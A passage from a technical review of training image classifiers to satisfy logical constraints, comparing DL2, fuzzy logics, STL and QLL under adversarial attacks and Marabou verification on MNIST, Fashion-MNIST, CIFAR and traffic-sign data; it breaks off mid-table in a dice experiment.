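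The rise from 0.02% to 93.47% on MNIST is therefore evidence for the whole procedure, including the search. Only the differences between the logics' results are evidence about the choice of translation, and the unknown weights affect those differences too. Comparing the 2023 preview with the 2024 study doesn't isolate the effect of the search either, because the rules, the amount of training data and the weighting also changed.

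### Stable outputs and correct labels

Standard robustness ignores the true label, so constraint security can include misclassified images. The published totals still limit the share of images that were both classified correctly when clean and stable under attack. In the 2024 MNIST experiment, the DL2 network classified 92.97% of images correctly and satisfied the constraint under attack on 80.82%. The share with both properties was therefore between 73.79% (92.97 + 80.82 − 100) and 80.82%.

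| Experiment | DL2, correct and stable (%) | Fuzzy logic, correct and stable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2024 | 73.8 to 80.8 | 84.5 to 91.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2024 | 37.4 to 58.1 | 62.1 to 75.2 |
| MNIST, 2025 | 89.3 to 92.4 | 78.5 to 86.3 |

The ranges don't overlap in any row, so the comparison doesn't depend on how many of the correct images are also stable. By this measure, fuzzy logic was better in both 2024 experiments despite its lower accuracy, and DL2 was better in 2025.

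These figures still do not measure empirical robust accuracy. With δ = 0.1, the rule guarantees an unchanged label only if the top two probabilities are more than 0.2 apart. Training can also encourage smaller margins, because a network that splits probability between classes has less room to change its output. Neither study reports the margins or runs attacks aimed at changing the label.

The same gap affects the baselines, because an output can break the rule without changing the label. A constraint security of 0.02% therefore doesn't by itself mean that an attacker could change nearly every prediction. On MNIST an attacker probably could, since the 2026 attack by Flinkow and colleagues left a small, normally trained network with no correct labels at a budget of only 0.2.

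### When the test repeats the training attack

The 2024 test used the same search as training, but with more steps. A network may therefore have learned to withstand that search, or to give it no useful gradients, without becoming robust.

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues found that attacks using the QLL loss sharply reduced constraint security for networks trained with other logics as well as Gödel logic. For classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, averaged over five training runs, it fell from 92.3% to 0.2% with Łukasiewicz logic, from 94.3% to 0.3% with product logic and from 93.3% to 0.2% with Yager logic. With DL2 it fell from 70.4% to 23.1%. Classification robustness requires the correct label, so nearly all the apparent robustness of the fuzzy-trained networks came from the weakness of the original attack.

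Their clean accuracy was a sign of this. The fuzzy-trained networks were as accurate as the baseline, at about 97.6%, while the DL2 networks averaged 97.1% and the QLL networks 96.1%. The QLL networks lost the most accuracy and were also the most robust to the QLL attack, under which they classified 67.7% of images correctly. A large gain in robustness without a loss of accuracy, like the one DL2 seemed to achieve in 2019, is therefore a reason to try another attack.

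The networks trained for standard robustness in 2024 and 2025 lost accuracy, so their training had some effect. How strong their test was is less clear. The DL2 and fuzzy losses are flat wherever the output has moved by less than δ, and for the DL2 network on Fashion-MNIST, 99.66% of random perturbations were in that flat region. If the attack could make progress only from the other 0.34%, 70 random starts would find a violation on at most about 21% of images. The attack found violations on 41.86% of images, so it must have had better starting points or some other gradient to follow.

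That makes a complete failure of the attack unlikely, but it doesn't show how many violations the attack missed. The 2024 study's verification test, on a different rule, proved far fewer images safe than the attack had suggested. For standard robustness, a stronger attack would have been easy to run. Using the output change itself as the loss, without subtracting δ and cutting the result off at zero, would give PGD a direction to follow from almost any random start.

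## Experiments with constraints that encode knowledge about the classes

A knowledge constraint encodes a fact about the classes, such as that cats resemble dogs more than frogs. In their 2024 study, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on three such constraints, using AutoPGD to search for violations as they had for standard robustness. After training, most of the networks violated the constraints less often under attack, but their classifications were not always more reliable. On one dataset, the network that best resisted violations misclassified more than four-fifths of the test images.

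### Groups of traffic signs

Flinkow and colleagues sorted the signs in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs, into six groups: speed limits, other prohibitions, ends of restrictions, mandatory signs, danger signs and "unique" signs. Their rule requires each group's combined probability to be at most 2% or at least 98% for every perturbation of up to 16/255, or about 0.06. The six probabilities sum to 100%, so they can't all be 2% or less, and the rule holds exactly when one group has at least 98%.

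| Training | Accuracy (%) | Constraint accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.66 | 96.64 | 63.61 |
| DL2 | 98.27 | 98.77 | 88.61 |
| Product | 98.27 | 98.87 | 92.77 |
| Yager | 98.23 | 99.15 | 93.08 |
| Gödel | 98.32 | 98.85 | 93.58 |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.05 | 98.95 | 94.21 |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.61 percentage points, far less than with standard robustness. One likely reason is that the baseline network was already confident enough to satisfy the rule on 96.64% of random perturbations.

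Flinkow and colleagues chose this rule to compare how the logics handle "and" and "or". DL2 and product logic, the two with a shadow-lifting "and", had the lowest constraint security of the five logics. The fuzzy logics differ by less than two points, which could be chance, but the results don't support the idea that shadow-lifting helps.

The formula does not include the true sign. A network that assigns 99% probability to "stop sign" satisfies the rule, even when the image shows a 100 km/h sign. So for a single image, the rule does not make it preferable to mistake a 100 km/h sign for another speed limit than for a stop sign, although Flinkow and colleagues describe it that way.

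The rule is stronger when it applies over the whole ball. Suppose the speed-limit group has a probability of 98% at one point in the ball and another group has 98% at a second point. The network's probabilities change continuously along the straight line between them, so the speed-limit group must have exactly 50% somewhere on that line, which the rule forbids. A network that satisfies the rule everywhere in the ball therefore predicts the same group throughout, and that group is correct throughout if it is correct on the clean image.

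Like the clothing rule, it doesn't protect against confusion between classes in the same group. After a small perturbation, a network can change its prediction from a 30 km/h limit to an 80 km/h limit and still satisfy the rule.

The attack in this experiment didn't look for such errors either. For a group with probability p, the DL2 loss is (p − 0.02) · (0.98 − p) when p is between 0.02 and 0.98, and zero otherwise. It is largest at p = 0.5, so the attack looked for images on which the network is undecided between groups. The rise from 63.61% to 94.21% shows that this attack found fewer undecided outputs, but not how often an attack could change the predicted sign.

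### Even and odd digits

The second rule is for MNIST, with a budget of 0.4. If the even digits together have a probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the true one must together have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The same applies with even and odd exchanged. In effect, for an image of a 4, the other even digits should be more probable than the odd digits, although a handwritten 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0.

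A wrong answer can satisfy this rule more easily than a right one. Suppose the network assigns 99% probability to 4 when the image shows a 4, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly. The other four even digits then have 0.44% in total and the five odd digits 0.56%, so the rule fails. Now suppose the network assigns 99% to 4 when the image shows a 7. Because the true digit is odd, leaving it out does not reduce the even total, which stays above 99%, and the rule holds easily.

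The baseline satisfied the rule on 29.08% of random perturbations and 25.18% of attacked images. These figures are close, so most failures probably come from how the network distributes probability on any image, attacked or not. Training with the Reichenbach implication raised constraint security to 99.94%, Łukasiewicz logic raised it to 99.93%, and DL2 to 72.39%. Accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 91.7% for every logic, compared with 91.43% for the baseline.

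Flinkow and colleagues also measured how often each half of the rule held only because its premise was false. For networks trained with Łukasiewicz logic, Yager logic and two versions of the Reichenbach implication, the premise about even digits was always true and the premise about odd digits was always false. These networks gave the even digits at least 60% of the probability on every image, including images of odd digits. (Their text swaps even and odd relative to their formula, but the argument is the same.)

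Such a network can still classify a 7 correctly. It might give the 7 a probability of 20% and each even digit 16%. The rule holds because the even digits' total of 80% is more than three times 20%, and the 7 has the highest score, but it leads by only four points. When the rule holds in this way, the odd digits have at most 25% in total, so at least one of the five even digits has 15% or more, and the true digit can lead by at most ten points. A network that satisfies the rule almost perfectly therefore has thin margins on the odd digits, and an attack on the label might well succeed more often than before.

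With Gödel logic, the two premises were false 94.45% and 94.96% of the time, so both were false at least 89% of the time. In those cases, neither the even digits nor the odd digits reached a total probability of 60%. The network therefore mostly satisfied the rule without strongly favoring either group.

### Satisfying a rule by suppressing the right answer

On CIFAR-10, the classifier became useless because it satisfied the rule vacuously. The rule has ten parts, one for each class. For example, if cat has a probability of at least 0.1, dog must be at least as probable as frog, and if ship has a probability of at least 0.1, airplane must be at least as probable as deer. The perturbation budget was 24/255, or about 0.09. The networks trained for 10 epochs before the constraint loss was added, so they had already learned something about the classes.

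A network can satisfy the part about cats vacuously, by lowering the probability of cat below 0.1 instead of raising the probability of dog above that of frog, but this makes its prediction wrong on a photograph of a cat. The network can't make all ten premises false, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.1. But it can give every image the same output, such as 0.8 for ship, 0.1 for airplane and very little for anything else. This output satisfies all ten parts under any perturbation, and it is right for one image in ten. Several of the trained networks were not much more accurate than that.

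| Implication used in training | Accuracy (%) | Constraint accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 62.83 | 64.96 | 36.96 |
| DL2 | 65.54 | 78.23 | 61.69 |
| Gödel | 58.94 | 65.08 | 86.08 |
| Goguen, b/a | 52.50 | 97.65 | 79.65 |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66 | 99.97 | 97.07 |
| Yager | 16.59 | 99.47 | 24.60 |
| Reichenbach, steeper version | 16.05 | 99.21 | 9.54 |
| Kleene-Dienes, max(1 − a, b) | 13.93 | 99.38 | 21.79 |
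| Reichenbach | 13.06 | 99.93 | 13.25 |

The network trained with Łukasiewicz logic has the highest constraint security, 97.07%, but at most 18.66% of the images can be both correctly classified and stable. Four other networks lost most of their accuracy and also broke the rule under attack more often than the baseline. Only DL2 improved both accuracy and constraint security.

The table shows an error in the Gödel result. The network broke the rule on 34.92% of random perturbations, with one perturbation per test image, so the true share of images without a violation in their ball can't exceed 65.08%. The share reported from the attack was 86.08%, which means the attack found violations for fewer images than random sampling did.

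The theoretical part of the same study had favoured the Reichenbach implication, in which a false conclusion pushes the premise towards false. This inference is logically valid, but the premise here is often about the correct class, so making it less true suppresses the right answer.

Accuracy fell below 20% with the three implications that push the premise down hard when the conclusion is badly false: Łukasiewicz, Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes. It stayed above 50% with Gödel's implication, which has no slope in the premise, and with Goguen's, which has very little when the conclusion is badly false.

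Training with DL2 also lowers the cat probability, but only until it falls below 0.1. With the fuzzy comparison, "cat is at least 0.1" still has a truth of 0.67 when the cat probability is 0.05. If dog is at 0.05 and frog at 0.20, the conclusion has a truth of 0.40, and the Reichenbach loss is 0.67 × (1 − 0.40), or 0.40. The network already satisfies the rule, but training keeps lowering the cat probability until it reaches zero. This difference may explain why the network trained with DL2 kept its accuracy, though the study didn't test this.

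The even-odd rule did not cause this damage because its premise is about the sum of five probabilities, and a network can lower that sum while still giving the true digit the highest score.

### A remedy for shortcuts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example of the problem in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels of all the 6s in the MNIST training set and added the rule that an image is a 6 if the network classifies it as a 9 when it is upside down. A network trained with DL2 satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the 6s in the test set but recognised none of them. It had learned to satisfy the rule by not classifying the rotated images as 9s.

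DL2 encourages this because its loss is the product u · v, where u is the violation of "the rotated image is not a 9" and v is the violation of "the image is a 6". The gradient that trains the network to recognise the 6 is therefore proportional to u, and it fades as the network gets better at not classifying the rotated image as a 9.

Li and colleagues replace the product with a weighted average, τu + (1 − τ)v. The weight τ starts at one half and changes during training, so both parts have a steady gradient at first. They also compute the weight on the constraint loss during training, from the average size of the violations, instead of fixing it. With these changes, the network recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and its overall accuracy rose from 89.4% to 98.8%.

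Shortcuts are still possible with this method. Li and colleagues prove that, once the weights have converged, the loss of an "or" is the smaller of the two violations, so a network that never predicts a 9 still has a loss of zero. The method changes the path that training takes, and in this experiment that path led to a better solution.

It also helped on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labelled images and 30,000 unlabelled ones. The rule required the total probability of each of 20 broad groups of classes, such as people, to be 0 or 1. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.0%, and satisfaction of the rule rose from 48.5% to 87.2%. DL2 raised satisfaction to 78.4%, but accuracy was 45.3%.

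Li and colleagues do report gains in robustness, but not in resistance to attack. They tested networks trained on MNIST on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 80.2% with their method, 75.4% for the baseline and 69.9% with DL2. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified images from STL10, accuracy was 35.4% with the rule and 32.6% without it, in both cases about 33 points lower than on CIFAR-10. None of these tests involved a search for a worst-case perturbation, so we don't know whether avoiding shortcuts makes a label harder to change.

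### Checking the rules at prediction time

All of these methods use the rules only during training. Two groups of researchers have instead used rules at prediction time. They argue that an attacker then has to make several outputs wrong in a consistent way. For example, if one rule is that every cat is an animal, an attacker who gets a motorbike classified as a cat must also get it classified as an animal.

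In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) used rules about the classes in a system for images that can belong to several classes at once. During training, a penalty based on product logic encourages the network to obey the rules, mainly on images with missing labels. At prediction time, the system computes the same penalty for each new image and rejects the image if the penalty is above a threshold.

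One of their examples has four classes and four rules: cats are animals, motorbikes are vehicles, vehicles are not animals, and every image belongs to at least one class. The penalty for "cats are animals" is the cat score times (1 − the animal score), and the other penalties follow the same pattern. The totals below use invented scores for a photograph of a motorbike.

| Situation | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | Total penalty |
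|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Attack changes cat and motorbike only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Attack changes all four | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

A threshold of 0.5 would detect the careless attack but miss the consistent one, which has the same penalty as the clean image.

Melacci and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on three datasets: photographs of animals, CIFAR-100 with its broader categories added, and images with labels for objects and their parts. The first attacker didn't know the rules and prepared the attack on a substitute network. The second knew everything about the system and added the rule penalty to the attack's objective, to look for wrong outputs that still satisfied the rules. Both attackers' perturbations were limited in the Euclidean norm, so the results aren't directly comparable with the max-norm results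 on standard robustness.

Rejection helped substantially on the animal images against the first attacker, who does not know the rules. It helped less on CIFAR-100, where the rules say only which broad category each class belongs to, because attacks often raised the scores of a wrong class and its matching category together. Against the second attacker, who knows the rules, the benefit of rejection shrank considerably on all three datasets. On the animal images, it still took larger perturbations to reduce accuracy by the same amount in networks trained with the rules than in networks trained without them. Melacci and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows the rules always succeeds if the perturbation budget is large enough.

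Their scoring favours rejection because they count a rejected image as correct whenever it carries a perturbation, however small. A system that rejected everything would therefore score 100% at every perturbation budget above zero. They limit this effect by choosing a threshold that rejects about 10% of clean validation images, but some of the improvement still comes from the scoring.

Neural Rejection, a defence that uses no rules, rejects images that are unlike the training data. On networks trained without constraints, it did about as well on average as rejection based on rules, which raises the question of how much the rules themselves contribute. Networks that used the rules in both training and rejection usually did better, at least in their best version.

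Vacuous satisfaction also affects rejection. If an attack pushes every class score towards zero, the rules' premises all become false, so most of the rules hold. Melacci and colleagues therefore gave ten times the usual weight to rules that require the network to choose one of the main classes.

### A second opinion from simpler detectors

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) leaves the main network unchanged and adds separate detectors for features such as shape and colour. Rules such as "a stop sign must be an octagon" connect the detectors to the main prediction. The pipeline, KEMLP, learns a weight for each detector and combines all the outputs into one probability.

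Suppose the main network has a weight of 1.5 and the octagon detector a weight of 2.5. An attack makes the main network classify a rectangular speed-limit sign as a stop sign, but the detector finds no octagon. The answer "stop sign" matches the main network's output and scores 1.5, while "not a stop sign" satisfies the rule and scores 2.5. The probability of a stop sign is then exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(2.5)), or 0.27, so the pipeline rejects the main network's answer. If the attack also makes the detector report an octagon, both answers satisfy the rule and the probability rises to 0.82.

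Gürel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 12 types of German traffic signs. The table shows accuracy under max-norm attacks, with budgets in units of 1/255.

| Main network | Tested | No attack (%) | 4 steps (%) | 8 steps (%) | 16 steps (%) | 32 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | alone | 99.38 | 67.31 | 43.13 | 13.50 | 3.63 |
| | in KEMLP | 98.28 | 85.39 | 71.76 | 48.89 | 26.13 |
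| Adversarially trained at 8 steps | alone | 93.72 | 84.21 | 71.76 | 43.16 | 13.01 |
| | in KEMLP | 96.79 | 92.08 | 81.58 | 59.18 | 30.61 |

At 8 steps, the rules and detectors brought a normally trained network to 71.76%, the same accuracy as the adversarially trained network on its own, and clean accuracy was 4.56 points higher. Against simulated stickers on stop signs, the pipeline raised a normally trained network's accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. All the figures in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests it used only 40 images.

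But these attacks had full access only to the main network. They weren't designed to fool the detectors, so they tested the adversarially trained network directly but KEMLP only in part. Gürel and colleagues also ran attacks on a copy they trained to imitate the whole pipeline, and report that KEMLP beat the alternatives there too. An attack on a copy can account for the effect of the rules, but it is usually weaker than one that uses the real system's gradients.

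Their theory has the same limitation. Suppose there are n detectors of each of two kinds: those whose signal implies the class, and those whose signal the class requires. Let α be the rate at which a detector is right when it should support the correct answer, and β the rate at which it wrongly supports the other answer. If the main network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, the pipeline's accuracy is at least

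1 − exp(−2n(α − β)²)

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, that is about 92% for five detectors of each kind and over 99% for ten. The proof assumes that the detectors err independently and that α and β stay the same under attack. An attacker who targets all the detectors with one perturbation violates both assumptions.

### When the attacker knows the rules

Attacks can fool several outputs at once, although this is harder than fooling one. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) describes attacks that fool chosen classifiers while largely preserving the accuracy of others given the same image. It also notes that, unless an attack is designed to avoid this, a perturbation aimed at one classifier may accidentally affect others, even when their concepts are unrelated.

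*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) reports that simple attacks on multi-label classifiers tend to produce contradictory labels, which a consistency check can detect. An attack that looks for labels consistent with the known relationships between classes gets past the check. According to *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024), researchers have studied attacks on multi-label classifiers much less than attacks on single-label classifiers. A defence that has survived the few available attacks may therefore have faced only weak ones.

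Melacci and colleagues reply that an attacker often won't know the rules. That may be true of private rules about a specialised product, but it is less convincing for rules anyone can guess, such as "cats are animals" or "stop signs are octagons".

Rules protect a classifier better when they limit what the attacker can submit. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) studied data on network intrusions and phishing, where the features of a genuine record must satisfy certain rules. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples that PGD produced broke these rules. In one domain, moving the examples to the nearest records that obeyed the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy. Even an attacker who knows such rules has to obey them. Rules about a classifier's outputs don't restrict the attacker in this way, because any image within the allowed perturbation size can still be submitted.

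A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because it covers every perturbation within the budget. A 2022 method by Yang and colleagues and a 2023 system named CARE both provide such certificates. They apply rules at prediction time, through a probabilistic model that combines the outputs of several networks. They first bound how far each network's output can move, for example with randomised smoothing, and then find the worst combined answer within those bounds.

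In the stop-sign example, suppose a certificate shows that no perturbation within the budget can make the detector detect an octagon. The attacker can then fool only the main network, and the probability of a stop sign stays at 0.27. Without a certificate for the detector, the worst-case probability is 0.82, and the rule provides no guarantee.

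## Experiments that attack and verify the same networks

An attack on a network can fail because the network obeys the rule or because the search was poor. A verifier can distinguish these cases if it finishes in time. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a verifier returns either a proof that the network obeys the rule or a counterexample. A counterexample shows that the attack missed a violation.

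Three studies of logical constraints report both attacks and proofs, and all three use the verifier Marabou for the proofs. In each study, training with a logic produced more proofs for at least some rules, but usually far fewer than would be expected from the attack scores.

### Clothes and traffic signs

In *Property-driven Training*, Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021) tested their networks only with attacks. They left verification for later, and said that early trials with the verifier Marabou had confirmed how hard it is to train a network that does well on verification. The later version of the paper, *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, added verification results.

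The networks had a single hidden layer of ReLUs. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST and a reduced set of German traffic signs. The traffic-sign set had ten classes, with 12,660 training images and 4,170 test images, all cropped to 48 by 48 grey pixels. DL2 translated the rules into losses, and the constraint loss was weighted 0.2 and cross-entropy 1. The training budget was ε = 0.1 on both datasets.

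Casadio and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD at increasing budgets and plotted the share of images on which each rule still held. Of the logical constraints used in training, Lipschitz robustness gave the best curves. The network trained for it kept standard robustness on 100% of images. The Lipschitz rule was also the hardest to defend, and only the network trained for it showed any resistance to attacks on that rule. Training for strong classification robustness, which sets a threshold on the true class's score, did not help against attacks on standard robustness.

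Lipschitz training also did best in formal verification. Marabou checked classification robustness on 200 test images at ε = 0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, it proved this property for 3 images (1.5%) with a normally trained network, 4 (2.0%) after training for strong classification robustness and 68 (34.0%) after Lipschitz training. One extra image is no evidence that training for strong classification robustness helped. On traffic signs, even Lipschitz training reached only 9 images (4.5%).

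The threshold applied to raw scores, so its DL2 loss is zero once the true class scores 0.52, even if another class scores 50.

The more informative Lipschitz result concerns the Fashion-MNIST network that provably satisfied standard robustness on all 200 images. With δ = 10, standard robustness guarantees that the label stays the same only if the true class leads by more than 20. The Lipschitz rule, with L = 10, would have guaranteed this for any lead above 2, but the attacks showed that the network often violated it.

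This study can't show how many violations the attacks missed, because the attacked networks had 100 hidden units and the verified ones had 30. The smaller size cuts the possible on-off patterns of the ReLUs from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2³⁰, or about a billion, and many of those never occur within a small ball. It also means that a gap between the curves and the proofs could come from size alone. The published table gives only the share of images proved, without dividing the rest into counterexamples and timeouts.

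### A logit threshold at the training budget

Flinkow and colleagues attacked and verified the same MNIST networks in their comparison of logics, revised in 2025. The rule required the true-class logit to be at least 3 for every perturbation of up to 0.4. They had used standard robustness in another MNIST experiment, but their tools could not verify it. A probability threshold would have needed softmax, which Marabou did not support for this purpose.

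To keep proofs feasible, they used a network with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 filters, followed by a layer of 16 units and the ten outputs. They wrote the rule in Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network must do, and Vehicle turned it into queries for the verifier Marabou. Marabou had 30 seconds for each of 500 randomly chosen test images, and the whole experiment took almost 19 hours.

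After training with either DL2 or fuzzy logic, the networks satisfied the rule on 100% of both random perturbations and attacked images. Marabou's results at the same budget were very different. The last three columns count images.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.50 | 79.68 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| DL2 | 93.07 | 100 | 73 | 283 | 144 |
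| Fuzzy logic | 94.87 | 100 | 27 | 266 | 207 |

Flinkow and colleagues report proof rates of 20.51% for DL2 (73 of 356 images) and 9.22% for fuzzy logic (27 of 293). These rates exclude images on which the verifier timed out. They would hold for all 500 images only if the same proportion of the timed-out images were safe, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

Some images were neither proved nor refuted, so each result is a range. With DL2, the rule holds on at least 73 of the 500 images and at most 217 (73 proved plus 144 undecided), or 14.6% to 43.4%. With fuzzy logic, it holds on at least 27 and at most 234 (27 proved plus 207 undecided), or 5.4% to 46.8%. DL2 had more proofs and more counterexamples, so its range falls inside the fuzzy logic range, and the experiment doesn't settle which logic did better.

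However, the timeouts don't fully explain the gap between the attack and verification results. Marabou found real violations on 56.6% of the images for DL2 and 53.2% for fuzzy logic, while the attack had found none.

The attack also performed poorly on the baseline network. It found no violation on 79.68% of test images, while Marabou found a counterexample for each of the 500 images it checked. Flinkow and colleagues attribute the high baseline score to the rule, which a network can satisfy trivially by giving every class a high logit. That explanation requires the network to meet the threshold throughout the ball, which it didn't do for any of the 500 images.

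The loss probably explains much of this. The DL2 loss for the rule is max(3 − z, 0), where z is the true-class logit, so it is flat wherever z is above 3. After training, every sampled random perturbation was in that flat region, so the attack could do little more than check its starting points. Training used the same kind of search, so once random starts stopped landing on violations, the constraint loss would have been zero on nearly every image and the network would have learned nothing more from it.

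The fuzzy loss has a second flat region. For this rule it is

max(3 − z, 0) / (3 + |z|)

If z is negative, 3 − z equals 3 + |z|, so the loss is exactly 1. A true-class logit of −1 gives the same loss as one of −50, and the gradient is zero in both cases, so the network can't learn from the worst violations. This may have reduced the number of proofs for the fuzzy-trained network, but with 207 timeouts we can't tell from the results.

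Even the 73 proofs for DL2 do not guarantee correct labels, because another class can have a higher logit than the true class even when the true-class logit meets the threshold. This must have happened on the 6.93% of test images that the DL2 network misclassified, since the true-class logit met the threshold at every sampled and attacked point. Flinkow and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would ensure the correct label by also keeping every other logit below the threshold. They did not use it because each image would have needed ten verifier queries instead of one.

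In the poster *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan conclude from these results that the training leads to some formal guarantees, but far fewer than the scores from training suggest. In their 2025 paper on property-driven training, Flinkow and colleagues describe the same experiment more negatively, as confirmation that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees". The poster's wording is closer to the counts, since the baseline had no proofs and both logics produced some. Both descriptions apply only to the images checked, because a proof about one test image does not cover images outside the test set.

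### Two attacks and a proof for each network

In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues published a larger experiment that can distinguish networks that withstand an attack because they are robust from those that withstand it because the attack is weak. For each logic, they trained five networks with different random seeds and attacked each network twice. The first attack used the loss from the logic used to train the network. The second used the QLL loss for every network, so they all faced the same test. Marabou then checked a fixed random subset of the test images, again with a limit of 30 seconds per image.

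The published proof rates for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are nearly all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that verification used 100 images for each of the five networks. The networks were again small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels. Flinkow and colleagues used the same training settings for every logic and did not tune them for any one logic.

The table gives the averages for classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2. The counterexample column is 100% minus the proved and undecided shares.

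| Training | Own attack survived (%) | Common attack survived (%) | Proved (%) | Undecided (%) | Counterexample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 63.2 |
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 99.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Product | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Yager | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
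| STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 96.0 |
| QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 |

When each network was tested with its own attack, Gödel logic gave the most robust networks and QLL the least robust. The common attack and the verifier both reversed this order. For this rule, the QLL loss is a form of cross-entropy, so an ordinary attack on the label would probably have reversed the order too.

STL is more surprising because its loss doesn't go flat when the rule holds, yet its networks survived 68.5% of their own attacks and only 8.2% of the common ones. Flinkow and colleagues show that the gradient of STL's "and" can point in quite a different direction from the gradient of the true maximum. An attack that follows it may target conditions that are far from failing.

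For QLL, the two attacks are the same attack run twice, and the small difference comes from chance. Marabou left 30.0% of images undecided for QLL, the largest share for any method. The attack changed the label on 32.2% of test images, while Marabou found counterexamples for only 24.0%, so the attack can probably break some of the undecided images. On average, the true robust accuracy of the QLL networks lies between about 46.0% and 67.8%. The same reasoning gives DL2 a range of 10.4% to 23.1%.

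These ranges don't overlap, so QLL was better than DL2 on average on this rule, although the five networks varied widely. The ranges are approximate because the attack and the verifier used different sets of images. With 100 images, a proof rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and repeating the training doesn't reduce this error if the images stay the same.

On Fashion-MNIST, also at ε = 0.2, Marabou proved that the rule held for 23.2% of images with the QLL network and for none with the DL2 or STL networks. The DL2 and STL networks had survived 62.1% and 70.1% of their own attacks, but these rates fell to 7.8% and 3.3% under the common attack.

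### Clothing, footwear and logit thresholds

The same study trained networks for the clothing rule and for a threshold on the true-class logit, set at 0.7 on MNIST and 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Neither kind of rule guarantees a stable label. In the table, the STL and QLL parameters are set to 5.

| Rule | Training | Own attack survived (%) | Common attack survived (%) | Proved (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
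| Clothing rule, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Baseline | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Threshold, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Baseline | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | STL and QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Threshold, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Baseline | – | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
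| | DL2 | 100.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 17.8 |
| | STL and QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |

The baseline's 19.0% proof rate on the clothing rule is probably an artefact. The rule doesn't apply to trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of the test set, so every network satisfies it on those images. A random subset of 100 images could easily contain 19 of them, which would explain why all five baseline networks had exactly the same proof rate. If so, none of the normally trained networks was proved to satisfy the rule on any image to which it applies.

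Leaving out those 19 images widens the gap between the logics' proof rates. DL2's rate becomes 12 of 81 images, or about 15%, and QLL's becomes 68 of 81, or about 84%. With the softest setting, p = 1, Marabou proved the rule for QLL on 97.4% of all images, or about 97% of the 81. QLL's accuracy in that setting was 84.4%, compared with 87.4% for the baseline and 86.9% for DL2.

For the threshold rule, STL and QLL use the same loss, and the DL2 loss differs only in being cut off at zero, so comparing them isolates the effect of the cut-off. On MNIST, removing the cut-off raised the proof rate from 24.2% to 93.4%. The remaining 6.6% were all timeouts, so Marabou found no counterexamples.

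But a higher proof rate for this rule does not necessarily mean a more reliable classifier. The STL and QLL networks for Fashion-MNIST classified 86.7% of test images correctly, and Marabou proved that they met the threshold on 99.0% of the subset it checked. If that subset is typical, at least 12.3% of images have a proof but are misclassified even without perturbation. These networks may have met the threshold partly by raising all ten logits together.

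### The two dice rules

For the dice experiments, the researchers rolled dice and took 340 colour photographs of them. They used 272 for training and 68 for testing, so each test image accounts for about 1.5 percentage points in the test results. They randomly altered the colours of the training images to add variety.

They trained networks to satisfy two rules at ε = 4/255. *Exactly one* requires the network to report one face from each pair of opposite faces. *Not both* only forbids reporting two opposite faces together, so a network that reports no faces satisfies it. In the table, STL and QLL again use a setting of 5, and Yager logic uses r = 2.

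| Training | Exactly one: own attack (%) | Common attack (%) | Proved (%) | Not both: own attack (%) | Common attack (%) | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 25.6 | 6.2 | – | 56.5 | 12.4 |
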